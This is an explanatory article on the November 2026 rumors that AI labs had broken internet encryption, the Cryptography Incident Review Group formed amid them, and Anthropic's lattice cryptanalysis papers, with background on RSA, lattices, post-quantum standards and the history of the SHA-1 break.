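# The Cryptography Incident Review Group and the AI encryption rumors of November 2026

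## What encryption rests on and what counts as a break

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a group of 21 cryptographers, serving in a personal capacity, who advise on disclosing and responding to breaks in cryptographic systems. It became public in late November 2026, during a wave of rumors that AI companies could break the encryption the internet depends on. Its first publication, the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), appeared on November 30 and covered mathematical results from the AI company Anthropic. How much such a result matters depends on which kind of encryption it affects and how much computing the attack would take.

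### One web connection

A browser uses two kinds of cryptography to open a page over HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock symbol. Symmetric cryptography encrypts the page itself. Both sides hold the same secret key, and a cipher, usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses it to scramble and unscramble the data. AES is fast, but a browser and a shop's server that have never connected before don't share a key, and if one sent a key to the other, anybody listening on the network could copy it. Mobile carriers avoid this problem by handing out SIM cards with a secret key already on them, but the web has no equivalent.

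Public-key cryptography lets the browser and the server agree on a shared key. Each side has a pair of keys, one public and one secret. They send each other fresh public values, and each combines the other's public value with its own secret one. Both get the same result, which becomes the shared key, while an eavesdropper who has seen only the public values cannot compute it. The browser must also make sure that it has reached the real shop, so the server sends a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches for the server's public key, and a digital signature that only the holder of the matching secret key could have made. AES then uses the shared key to encrypt the rest. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) describes the same division of labor between public and shared keys.

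So a flaw in the public-key part is enough to make the whole connection insecure, even if AES is sound. An attacker who can compute the shared key can read the session, and one who can forge signatures can pose as the shop.

### Hardness that nobody has proved

Every public-key system depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible in the other. In RSA, the oldest system still in wide use, the public key contains a number *N* that is the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, and recovering them from *N* is called the factoring problem. Elliptic-curve systems start from a public point *P* on a curve and a rule for adding points. The secret key is a whole number *k*, and the public key is the sum of *k* copies of *P*. Finding *k* from *P* and the public key is called the discrete logarithm problem.

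RSA keys are commonly 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, published on December 1, 2026, notes that AI had helped factor two smaller challenge numbers, RSA-260 (260 digits) and RSA-896 (896 bits), and attributes both results to computing effort, not to a flaw in the mathematics.

No one has proved that this encryption is secure. Cryptographers assume that factoring is hard because many capable people have failed to find a fast method, and they call such a belief a hardness assumption. The missing proof is tied to P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science: whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A fast, practical method for all such problems would defeat essentially all the encryption in use, which is why Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI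 models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, put P versus NP at the center of their story on the rumors. Most experts expect the answer to be no (P≠NP). This was still a conjecture on November 24, 2026, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about new AI proofs of an algebraic analogue that researchers had long treated as a warm-up problem (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Even a proof that P≠NP would not establish that RSA is safe, because it would show only that the hardest problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, and nobody has shown that factoring is one of them.

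*Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) argues that such a proof would do no damage, because it would only confirm what mathematicians already believe, and an attack needs a new idea. That is right about proofs that confirm a belief, but widely held beliefs can also turn out to be wrong. OpenAI refuted one of them, the exponential time hypothesis, as Cook had reported a month earlier in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). The hypothesis concerned formulas in *n* true-or-false variables. It held that, in the worst case, the time needed to find out whether any assignment of values makes the formula true grows exponentially with *n*.

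AES has no proof of security either. Cook quotes a remark by Ian Cassels that cryptography is "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". RSA and elliptic curves are nearly all mathematics, which gives a clever attacker something to work with, but AES is mostly muddle, and users can lengthen its keys if they need more margin. Pimpale adds that many kinds of functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, so it would be surprising if all of them failed, whereas only a few highly structured operations are suitable for public-key encryption.

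### Quantum computers and the standards of 2024

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which did not then exist, could efficiently solve both factoring and discrete logarithms. RSA and elliptic curves are vulnerable because the problems they rely on contain a repeating sequence. The secret can be worked out from the length of the repeat, which a quantum computer is very good at finding. AES contains no such repetition, and a large quantum computer would help far less against it. Popular accounts often describe a quantum computer as trying all the answers at once, an idea Aaronson corrects at the top of his blog. NIST (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, comes close to this idea when it describes a quantum computer sifting through a vast number of potential solutions.

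No existing quantum computer is anywhere near large enough, but NIST began looking for replacements in 2015. It did so partly because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once the machine exists, and partly because new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to reach products, according to a NIST estimate cited by Pimpale. The agency assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries and on August 13, 2024 issued three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist large quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, handles key exchange, and ML-DSA, formerly Dilithium, handles signatures. SLH-DSA also handles signatures but uses different mathematics, and NIST chose it as a backup in case ML-DSA proved vulnerable. None of the three was a backup for ML-KEM, and NIST was still evaluating candidates for one in 2024.

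| System | Job | What its security rests on | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Signatures, key exchange | Factoring | Fails |
| Elliptic curves | Signatures, key exchange | Discrete logarithms | Fails |
| ML-KEM | Key exchange | Structured lattices | No practical attack known |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | No practical attack known |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | No practical attack known |
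| AES | Encrypting the data | No single mathematical problem | Holds, with long enough keys |

Two accounts of how far the change had gone by December 2026 seem to conflict, but both can be true, because a service can support a new algorithm while still relying on an older one. Privacy International wrote that most encrypted services still relied on RSA or elliptic curves. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits, wrote that most web servers and browsers supported ML-KEM, as did Signal and iMessage. Ryan found ML-DSA much rarer, because the danger that recorded traffic will be decrypted later makes key exchange more urgent than signatures. On December 3, 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's results, NIST (2026) said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

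### Structured and unstructured lattices

A lattice is an infinite, regular grid of points. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, suggests picturing points on a huge sheet of graph paper, then in three dimensions, then in hundreds or thousands. A typical lattice problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given location off the grid. The answer is easy to see on paper, but in several hundred dimensions, with an awkward enough description of the grid, no known method finds it in feasible time.

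ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a version of this with the name "learning with errors". The public key consists of a table of numbers *A* and a list *b*, where

*b* = *As* + *e* (mod *q*).

Here *s* is the secret, *e* is a list of small random errors, and "mod *q*" means that the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number *q*, as hours do on a clock. Without the errors, these would be ordinary linear equations that a student could solve for *s*. The errors make the problem hard because the usual method of combining equations also combines the errors, until they hide the answer.

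In an unstructured lattice, every entry of *A* is random and independent of the others, which makes *A* large. The designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead built *A* from square blocks, 256 numbers on a side, in which the first column determines the rest. Each later column is the previous one moved down one place, with the bottom number wrapping around to the top and changing sign. So 256 numbers describe a block that would otherwise need 65,536, which makes keys smaller and the arithmetic faster. For more security, the standards use more blocks of the same size. Lattices with this regularity are called structured lattices, and the family NIST chose is called module lattices.

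The risk is that an attacker could use the regularity too. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), written by a persistent critic of ML-KEM, quotes the reassurance in Kyber's official security analysis that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". Ryan described the most practical attacks in much the same way on December 1, 2026. The reassurance covers only known attacks, though, and one of the lattice papers that Anthropic published on November 30 describes an attack that does use the structure, although it needs far more computing resources than older attacks for keys of the sizes in use.

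Ben-Sasson goes further and argues that lattices are full of patterns, that AI excels at spotting patterns, and that cryptography built on hash functions is therefore more resistant. He has a stake in this, because he runs a company whose products use hash-based methods. He also does not clearly separate the regular grid pattern found in all lattices, including unstructured ones, from the additional algebra in structured lattices that worries cryptographers.

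### Security levels and asymptotic cost

Cryptographers measure a system's strength by the number of operations the best known attack needs, written as a power of two. A system with 128-bit security takes about 2^128 operations to break, which is also the number of possible keys for AES-128. Each extra bit doubles the work, so 2^128 operations is about 18 billion billion times as many as 2^64.

Stevens, Karpman and colleagues, who carried out the attack on the SHA-1 hash function described below, estimate that it took the equivalent of about 2^63 SHA-1 computations, or 110 graphics processors running for a year. At that rate, 2^128 computations would take a billion such processors about four trillion years, roughly 300 times the age of the universe.

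Such figures apply to one key size. Theorists more often ask about asymptotic running time, which is how the running time of an attack grows as keys get larger. If *n* is the size of the key, an attack may take exponential time, such as 2^*n*, or polynomial time, such as *n*^3. Quasi-polynomial time, such as *n*^(log *n*), falls between the two. For *n* = 256, with logarithms to base 2, the three formulas give 2^256, 2^24 and 2^64.

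Formulas like these leave out constant factors, which can be enormous. Suppose that attack A takes 2^*n* steps and attack B takes 2^200 × *n*^3. B is far better asymptotically, and a theorist would be right to call it a major advance. At *n* = 128, however, A needs 2^128 steps and B needs 2^221. B needs fewer steps only when *n* is 224 or more. If everyone uses keys with *n* = 128, discovering B puts no one's data at immediate risk. But it shows that the underlying problem is easier than people had thought, and someone may later reduce the constant factor.

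### From a weakened assumption to a working attack

The word "break" covers results of varying severity. The mildest weaken an assumption without giving anyone a better attack on a system in use. One example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, led to classical (non-quantum) attacks on structured lattices that are asymptotically slightly faster than exponential. A theoretical break is more serious. It is an attack that needs less work than the best earlier attack, or less than the designers claimed any attack would need, but it may still require far too much computation to run. A practical break is an attack that someone could carry out against systems in use.

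Every stage of the breaking of SHA-1 was public. SHA-1 is a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits. Digital signatures cover the fingerprint rather than the full document. If an attacker can produce two documents with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on the harmless one is equally valid for the other. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible messages than fingerprints. Security depends on nobody being able to find one, and a blind search for a collision in SHA-1 takes a little over 2^80 computations.

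In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang described an attack that would find a SHA-1 collision in 2^69 computations, some 2,500 times fewer than brute force. The break was theoretical, since that much computation was out of reach at the time. *The first collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, recounts that other researchers then found collisions in shortened versions of the function, NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, and by 2013 the estimate was down to 2^61 computations. In 2012 the security expert Bruce Schneier calculated that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018, which he thought criminals could afford. In 2017 Stevens and colleagues produced two PDF files with different visible contents and the same SHA-1 fingerprint. This took 2^63.1 computations, or about 6,500 years of processor time plus 100 years on graphics processors. That was over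 four times the 2013 estimate, partly because the estimate left out the inefficiencies of real hardware.

The theoretical break had given the industry twelve years' warning, but much of the industry ignored it. SHA-1 was still common in 2017 in signatures on documents and web certificates, which Stevens and colleagues attributed largely to the belief that a real collision was impractical.

Other systems have been broken with less warning. Pimpale cites SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum selection process, which fell to a practical attack in 2022. Someone may also use an attack before the public knows about it. In May 2012 researchers found Flame, espionage malware in the Middle East that experts have linked to a state. It had infected Windows machines by posing as a legitimate update with a forged signature. Stevens and colleagues report that the forgery depended on a previously secret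 collision attack against MD5, an older relative of SHA-1.

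## How the rumors of an AI encryption break began and spread

By the last week of November 2026, many people believed that an AI company had found an attack on the encryption behind the whole web and was keeping it secret. This was partly true. Anthropic had privately shared an unpublished result on lattice cryptography that month, as Knodel recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). Several members of CIRG had held the result since November 16. But the version of the rumor that spread furthest was about factoring and RSA, and nobody produced any evidence for it.

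Accounts differ on when the rumor began. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) summarizes an article that traced it to a blog post by Scott Aaronson on November 25. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, wrote that it had been building for two weeks before the lattice papers came out on November 30. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft fact-check opened on November 28, found speculation on X as early as October and anonymous posts in November. Aaronson wrote that he was raising the subject because people had been hounding him about it, which supports the earlier dates. He did not start the rumor, but he was well known and vouched for part of it, and headlines repeated his word "bombshell".

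### Why people believed it

AI had been settling famous open problems for two months. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, on the recommendation of an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Aaronson (2026) wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, the next day that one of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove for as long as he had known her. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of VP≠VNP, the algebraic analogue of P≠NP, and OpenAI released its own later that day.

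VP≠VNP concerns two formulas, the determinant and the permanent, that each turn an *n* × *n* table of numbers into a single number. A computer can calculate the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that is polynomial in *n*. As Aaronson explained on November 24, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) of these operations, where *c* is a constant, and this number eventually exceeds any polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs came with a version that the proof-checking program Lean had verified.

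None of this weakens encryption. A proof of VP≠VNP shows that a certain calculation is hard, while breaking encryption requires an easy way to do a calculation that was thought to be hard. The Riemann hypothesis seems more relevant to RSA because it concerns the distribution of prime numbers, but America 2.0 pointed out that results of this sort have mainly helped mathematicians prove how fast existing factoring methods run. People inferred more generally that systems this good at mathematics could probably find attacks too.

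They already had some evidence for that. In July Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model improved the best known attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours to do this, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Newsroom America also mentions a November report from Google DeepMind, whose researchers said that AI agents under human supervision had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems. The factoring records set with AI help were weaker evidence, because they came from well-organized computing. Scientific American called the record number, RSA-260, tiny compared with those in modern use.

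Cook observed on November 28 that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the areas of mathematics with recent AI-assisted proofs. He considered this a bit of evidence, but not proof, that the labs were holding something back. The gap could also have meant that nobody had tried very hard, or that people had tried and failed. Anthropic was in fact holding back a result, but it didn't break anything in use.

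### The post of November 25

On Wednesday, November 25, Aaronson (2026) briefly discussed encryption in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post mostly about the latest proofs. OpenAI had just proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n*^(9/4), settling a question open since the late 1960s. Aaronson expected more such results, including hardness proofs and fast new algorithms, and predicted that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". He added that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources," that the AI labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells in that area".

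He was "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were, and would remain so until he saw details or heard directly from someone at a lab. He worried that people had garbled the exact claims as they passed them along. He told readers who mainly wanted to know whether their Bitcoin was safe, or whether the elliptic-curve signature scheme ECDSA had been broken, to go elsewhere for rumors.

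Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from misreading this post. Aaronson gave no date for his prediction and never wrote that a lab already had a working attack on a deployed system. But the criticism is only partly fair to the readers, because "that area" refers back to algorithms that break deployed systems, so it was natural to put the two statements together.

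Two days later he narrowed the claim. *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) is a mock transcript of a phone call from a financial newsletter writer named Rich Midwit. In it, Aaronson says he has "specific information" that the labs will soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis that will put no deployed system in imminent danger. He cannot say more on the record. He has also heard endless rumors of breaks that would be dangerous. He has nothing specific on those, but he takes them seriously because earlier rumors about mathematics at the labs had proved right and because it would take astonishing luck for every current protocol to survive. The post, which was up by November 27, contained an accurate description of what Anthropic published three days later.

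### From "bombshell" to broken RSA

The press had already reported on the first post. *Nature* ran "Has AI just cracked Internet encryption? Rumoured 'bombshell' stuns scientists" on November 26, and the *Guardian* followed on November 28 with "AI labs sitting on 'bombshell' revelations that could cause global chaos, experts warn". Both articles were more cautious than their headlines. According to America 2.0, *Nature* wrote that "the rumours could not be confirmed" and explained that even a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use. The *Guardian* acknowledged that AI companies had announced nothing concrete about encryption.

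Less careful outlets dropped the qualifications. On the same Saturday, The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) opened by saying that AI was "no longer a force for good", mentioned human extinction, and said that "leading experts" believed the rumors. Aaronson had cited unnamed sources and said he was unsure what they were describing.

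By November 27, people were evidently asking Aaronson whether the labs had broken RSA. He had mentioned neither factoring nor RSA on November 25, but on November 27 he first asks his imaginary caller whether the call is about the labs breaking RSA. According to Newsroom America, the story soon became a claim that AI had made a breakthrough in factoring. It is unclear who first made that claim. RSA was an easy guess, since popular explanations of encryption mostly use it and the factoring records had been in the news. Other posts claimed a proof that P=NP. Neither claim came with a paper, a demonstration or a named witness.

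Prominent people then repeated the rumor. Elon Musk wrote over the weekend that he was hearing "from a few people" that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048, as Tangermann reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026). An Anthropic engineer had also posted a link to CIRG's new website, which listed a statement as forthcoming, and readers took this as another sign that the rumor was true. On Monday morning, November 30, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that its experts were "intensively reviewing" claims of a break in RSA-2048. Tangermann's headline wrongly claimed that the agency had warned that RSA may have been cracked. A security agency has to investigate such a claim even if it thinks the claim is probably false, but people took the review as one more reason to believe the rumor.

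### Doubts over the weekend

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published a statement on November 28. Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) summarizes it as saying that the company had seen no specific, actionable information pointing to an immediate practical threat. No public information confirmed the rumors of a polynomial-time factoring method, and nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of a major blockchain's signature scheme. Sina's *AI“攻破”加密货币安全？* (2026) says the Coinbase statement reported no credible evidence of a direct threat to customers' assets.

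Coinbase has an interest in keeping its customers calm, but it commented only on what was public and what it had seen, which left open what a lab might be holding privately. It also acknowledged that estimates of the resources a future quantum computer would need to attack some cryptography had fallen, and that AI-assisted research had found weaknesses in a proposed post-quantum signature design before anyone deployed it.

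Cook doubted the rumor on more general grounds. He argued that proving a widely believed theorem breaks nothing, and he thought that finding an attack takes more creativity than settling a conjecture. The second reason might have been a good one a year earlier, but the HAWK attack in July was already a counterexample. His argument works better against people who took the Riemann proof as a sign that RSA was about to fall.

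America 2.0 rated the evidence for an RSA break "low" and listed what would change the rating, such as a published factoring algorithm that outside cryptographers had checked, or a 2,048-bit key factored by a method others could rerun. It also raised the possibility, which most of the coverage missed, that an AI system could expose many keys by finding mistakes in how they were generated, even if the mathematics of RSA stayed sound. Researchers had already found such mistakes without any advance in factoring. In 2012 they recovered the keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had generated them with too little randomness, and in 2017 they found a flaw in Infineon security chips that made some 2,048-bit keys practical to factor.

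The cryptographers who commented publicly were mostly trying to calm the rumors. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT wrote of a "steady stream of speculation on social media" about AI labs breaking cryptography. Martin reports that Nadim Kobeissi said he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA. Readers who trusted Kobeissi now knew that the rumor had some basis but that the popular version was wrong.

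### The hashed title

On Sunday, November 29, Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Cardano, said he had received a briefing on Anthropic's paper. He posted a hash of its title, a short fingerprint like those SHA-1 produces. This is a standard way to prove later that you knew something without revealing it now, because once the title is public, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one he posted.

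Although a good hash function can't be run backwards, anyone can guess a title, hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. The usual protection is a salt, a long random string added to the text before hashing, which makes guessing hopeless. Mowshowitz notes that Hoskinson did not use one. The title of a technical paper is mostly standard terms in a fairly predictable order, and Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to go through plausible titles. He had a match by 7:10 on Monday morning.

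The title began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank", followed by the type of algebraic structure involved. It contradicted most of what people had been saying since Wednesday, because the attack was on lattices, not factoring, and needed a quantum computer. The term "quasi-polynomial" didn't settle how much computation the attack would take at real key sizes. After DeBono posted the title, Reuters reported from anonymous sources that Anthropic was planning an announcement on post-quantum encryption. Anthropic confirmed the result in a thread at about 6 p.m., some eleven hours after DeBono's post.

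### Aaronson's critics and his reply

By then Aaronson had become the main target of the backlash. The *Financial Times* called his post of November 25 "very annoying". Hundreds of people on social media, by his count, accused him of rumor-mongering or attention-seeking, and some of the abuse was antisemitic. One of his accusers, an investor in the quantum computing company D-Wave, demanded that the University of Texas fire him.

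On December 1, Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, complained of "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI companies cracking encryption. He doubts that large quantum computers are coming, and wrote that engineers have never used a quantum computer to factor a number larger than 15. Knodel thought the rumors had made a catastrophe seem imminent, and her article appeared under the line that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

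Aaronson (2026) answered in *Now It Can Be Told* on November 30, a few hours after the title came out. He wrote that his crime was refusing to lie when commenters on his blog asked him directly, as he had refused for 21 years. He compared himself to a man asked about a closed bag who has heard meowing and is almost certain there is a cat inside. Others say the bag also holds venomous snakes and live Ebola, which the man can neither confirm nor rule out. Aaronson repeated that the result posed no imminent danger, because the attack needed a quantum computer and had enormous constant factors, and the affected systems were apparently never used alone, so an attacker would also have to break a second scheme. He did not understand why Anthropic hadn't simply released the paper once the rumors began.

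He has the stronger argument on accuracy, because the cat was there and he had described it correctly on November 27. His defense of the first post is weaker. He could have declined to comment without lying, but he chose to use the words "virtually certain" and "bombshells" before a large audience when, by his own account, he did not know what the result was. Kobeissi gave readers more useful information in a short post about what the result was *not*.

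The reply also shows how easily people exaggerate a result they haven't read. Aaronson knew only the title and what he had heard when he wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". That evening, in the thread that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, although it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

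### What the lattice papers bore out

| Part of the rumor | What the papers of November 30 showed |
|---|---|
| An AI lab had an unpublished result in cryptanalysis | True of Anthropic, which found it with unreleased Claude models |
| The result was a major one | True in theory: asymptotically faster than earlier quantum attacks on some structured-lattice problems |
| The lab was keeping it quiet | True for a few weeks in November, while outside cryptographers and the US government had drafts |
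| AI had found a fast way to factor, or had broken RSA | No support; the papers concern lattices |
| AI had proved that P=NP | No support |
| Bitcoin and other blockchains were open to theft | No support; the main target was the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| Encryption in use was in immediate danger | Contradicted for this attack, which is far slower than existing methods at real key sizes |

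The other three papers were evidence against the rumor, since they raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. None of the four showed whether the labs had found anything else. Aaronson had left that question open, and within days it emerged that Anthropic and OpenAI had each found separate weaknesses, which they had reported to the US government and were not publishing.

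## Who the members are and how the group was launched

The website that people found on Sunday, November 29, was sparse. In two sentences, CIRG described itself as a group of cryptographers that aims "to review and help navigate cryptanalytic advances" and advises on how to disclose a break, inform the people it affects and plan for resilience. Below that were an email address for anyone who wanted to contribute, a link marked "Forthcoming statement" that did not yet lead to a statement, and 21 names with affiliations. The page ended with a note that members serve in a personal capacity. It had no date, no named chair and no mention of AI.

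### The 21 members

CIRG did not publish its members' research areas. The areas listed in the table come from professional profiles for Boneh, Green, Lyubashevsky, Thaler and Vaikuntanathan, and from each person's best-known published work for the others.

| Member | Affiliation given by CIRG | Main research area |
|---|---|---|
| Divesh Aggarwal | National University of Singapore | Lattice problems and their complexity |
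| Dan Boneh | Stanford University | Applied cryptography, computer security |
| Alessandro Chiesa | EPFL | Zero-knowledge and succinct proofs |
| Giacomo Fenzi | EPFL | Succinct proofs |
| Matthew Green | Johns Hopkins University | Applied cryptography, privacy |
| Nadia Heninger | UC San Diego and Inria Saclay | Cryptanalysis of deployed systems |
| Aayush Jain | Carnegie Mellon University | Program obfuscation, hardness assumptions |
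| Yael Tauman Kalai | MIT | Proof systems, checking outsourced computation |
| Huijia (Rachel) Lin | University of Washington | Program obfuscation, secure computation |
| Vadim Lyubashevsky | IBM Research | Practical lattice encryption and signatures |
| Alexander May | Ruhr University Bochum | Cryptanalysis of RSA, lattices and codes |
| Daniele Micciancio | UC San Diego | Lattice problems and lattice cryptography |
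| Phong Nguyen | Inria Paris and ENS/PSL | Lattice algorithms, cryptanalysis |
| Chris Peikert | University of Michigan | Foundations of lattice cryptography |
| Jonathan Rouach | QEDIT and ZKProof.org | Zero-knowledge proofs in industry |
| Noah Stephens-Davidowitz | Cornell University | Lattice problems and their complexity |
| Stefano Tessaro | University of Washington | Security proofs for cryptographic schemes |
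| Justin Thaler | Georgetown University and a16z | Verifiable computing, complexity theory |
| Eran Tromer | Boston University | Side-channel attacks, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Vinod Vaikuntanathan | MIT, RESI and Duality Technologies | Homomorphic encryption, lattice cryptography |
| Ryan Williams | MIT | Computational complexity |

A third of the group works mainly on lattices: Aggarwal, Lyubashevsky, Micciancio, Nguyen, Peikert, Stephens-Davidowitz and Vaikuntanathan. Their expertise includes the algebra that separates structured lattices from unstructured ones. In August 2026 Micciancio co-organized CLAW, a one-day meeting in Santa Barbara on algebraic and geometric lattice methods in cryptography. CIRG hasn't said when it chose its members. They may have been picked with the first case in mind, since several members knew from November 16 that it would be about lattices, or the mix may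 simply reflect who knows whom.

Another six, Chiesa, Fenzi, Kalai, Rouach, Thaler and Tromer, work on proof systems. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can show, for example, that a payment is valid without revealing the amount. A succinct proof is a short certificate that a long computation was done correctly. The a16z crypto staff profile *Justin Thaler* credits him with the first implementation of a general-purpose interactive proof system, in 2011, and with a standard survey of the subject. Many blockchain projects rely on such proofs, so these members know a part of the industry that would have a lot to replace after a serious break in the cryptography.

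Williams studies how much computation problems require, a field called complexity theory. He is best known for showing that slightly faster algorithms for some problems would prove that others are hard. His background is useful to a group that has to interpret claims about asymptotic complexity. Jain and Lin worked with Amit Sahai on program obfuscation, which lets people run a program without learning how it works. The three built an obfuscation scheme whose security is based on well-studied hardness assumptions. Much of that work involves determining exactly which assumptions a scheme needs and how far to trust them.

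The applied cryptographers have more experience with systems in use. Heninger led the 2012 study that recovered the keys of tens of thousands of network devices. Boneh's subjects include web security, mobile devices and cryptanalysis, according to Stanford HAI's *Dan Boneh*. Green has designed and analyzed systems for wireless networks, payments and the protection of digital content. He had also discussed Anthropic's July findings on AI cryptanalysis the day after they came out, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026).

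The biggest gap in the group's expertise is in symmetric ciphers, the subject of one of those July findings. Besides the attack on HAWK, Anthropic had improved an attack on reduced-round AES, a weakened version of the cipher that scrambles the data fewer times than full AES does. None of the 21 members works mainly on designing or attacking such ciphers. Tessaro has proved results about schemes built from ciphers and hash functions, and Tromer helped develop attacks that recover AES keys from the timing of a computer's memory, but those attacks exploit the way a program runs AES, not a weakness in the cipher's mathematics. The list doesn't include Joan Daemen or Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES; Eli Biham, who co-invented one of the main methods for attacking symmetric ciphers; or Xiaoyun Wang, whose team weakened SHA-1.

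The gap made no difference to the first case, which was about lattices, and CIRG could ask outsiders for help with a future one. The group's expertise in elliptic curves is also fairly limited. Boneh is famous for encryption schemes built on them, and Heninger and Nguyen have published attacks on faulty signatures, but none of the 21 is known chiefly for work on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Quantum computing is a secondary interest for several members. Thaler lists it among his fields in *Curriculum Vitae*, and Aggarwal has published quantum algorithms for lattice problems.

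### Steve Weis's two posts

Most people heard about the group from Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic who wasn't a member. Early on November 29, he posted the group's name and web address on X, with no other text. *Anthropic 工程师密码学相关帖子吸引 500 多万人围观* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the time as 16:29 in Beijing, or 3:29 a.m. in New York. It also says Weis wrote his doctorate at MIT under Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA.

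After days of rumors that an AI lab had broken RSA, an engineer at one of the AI labs pointed to an incident review group without explanation. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday on Sunday, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Block, which Kanchwala cites in *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. According to 杨, it had 5.6 million by Monday morning in Beijing, and a popular reply called it the worst possible way to tease an announcement.

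According to Torpey (2026), in *Top Cryptographers Form Emergency Group in Case AI Breaks the Internet*, Weis posted a clarification later on November 29, about eight hours after his first post. He wrote that CIRG was "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group". He said he had shared the link because he liked the group's goal, and that people should not read the post as an announcement or a deliberate hint. He admitted that he should have included this context the first time. Wheatley (2026), in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability*, concluded that the first post had inadvertently fed the speculation. That seems right, since eight hours was a long time to leave the post unexplained.

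Vaikuntanathan, one of the members, also tried to calm things down that Sunday. He wrote on X that some of the talk about AI labs breaking cryptography was exaggerated and some "flat out wrong". But he thought attempts to break cryptographic systems now had to include the strongest AI models, because much of the evidence for a system's security is that people have tried to break it and failed. He noted that "these models exclusively live in the frontier labs". He also wanted designers to give up some efficiency for safer assumptions, and to have replacements ready before anything broke.

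An edit by another member drew suspicion the same day. MIT had hosted a workshop on lattice cryptography on November 16 and 17, with its program on GitHub, which keeps a public record of every change. Torpey reports that about seven hours after Weis's first post, Fenzi changed the title of a 30-minute second-day panel from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Ethan Heilman, a Cloudflare researcher, noticed the change and posted about it, but acknowledged that the panel might have been about Anthropic's public work, such as the July attack on HAWK.

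That caution was fair at the time, but the possibility it raised looks less likely now, because Anthropic gave several members its new results on the workshop's first day, the day before the panel. If Fenzi meant the edit to keep the unpublished work quiet, it had the opposite effect, because it led far more people to see the old title than would have looked up the program of a finished workshop.

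### Whether Anthropic set up the site

The public evidence doesn't support an online claim that Anthropic created the site. Weis, who is not a member of the group, denied it, and none of the 21 members listed an affiliation with Anthropic. Otto asked the company about the group and the rumors and got no answer.

Anthropic and CIRG were clearly in contact. Anthropic gave results to several members two weeks before the launch, an Anthropic employee publicized the site, and the "Forthcoming statement" turned out to be about Anthropic's work. Anthropic may have consulted outside experts who then organized themselves, or the group may have already existed and taken on its first case. The group may also have formed at Anthropic's suggestion, which public evidence neither confirms nor rules out. The claim that circulated was stronger than that, and it is unsupported. Weis has an obvious interest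 in the answer, and CIRG hasn't said who registered the site or pays for it.

### A calming body that caused alarm

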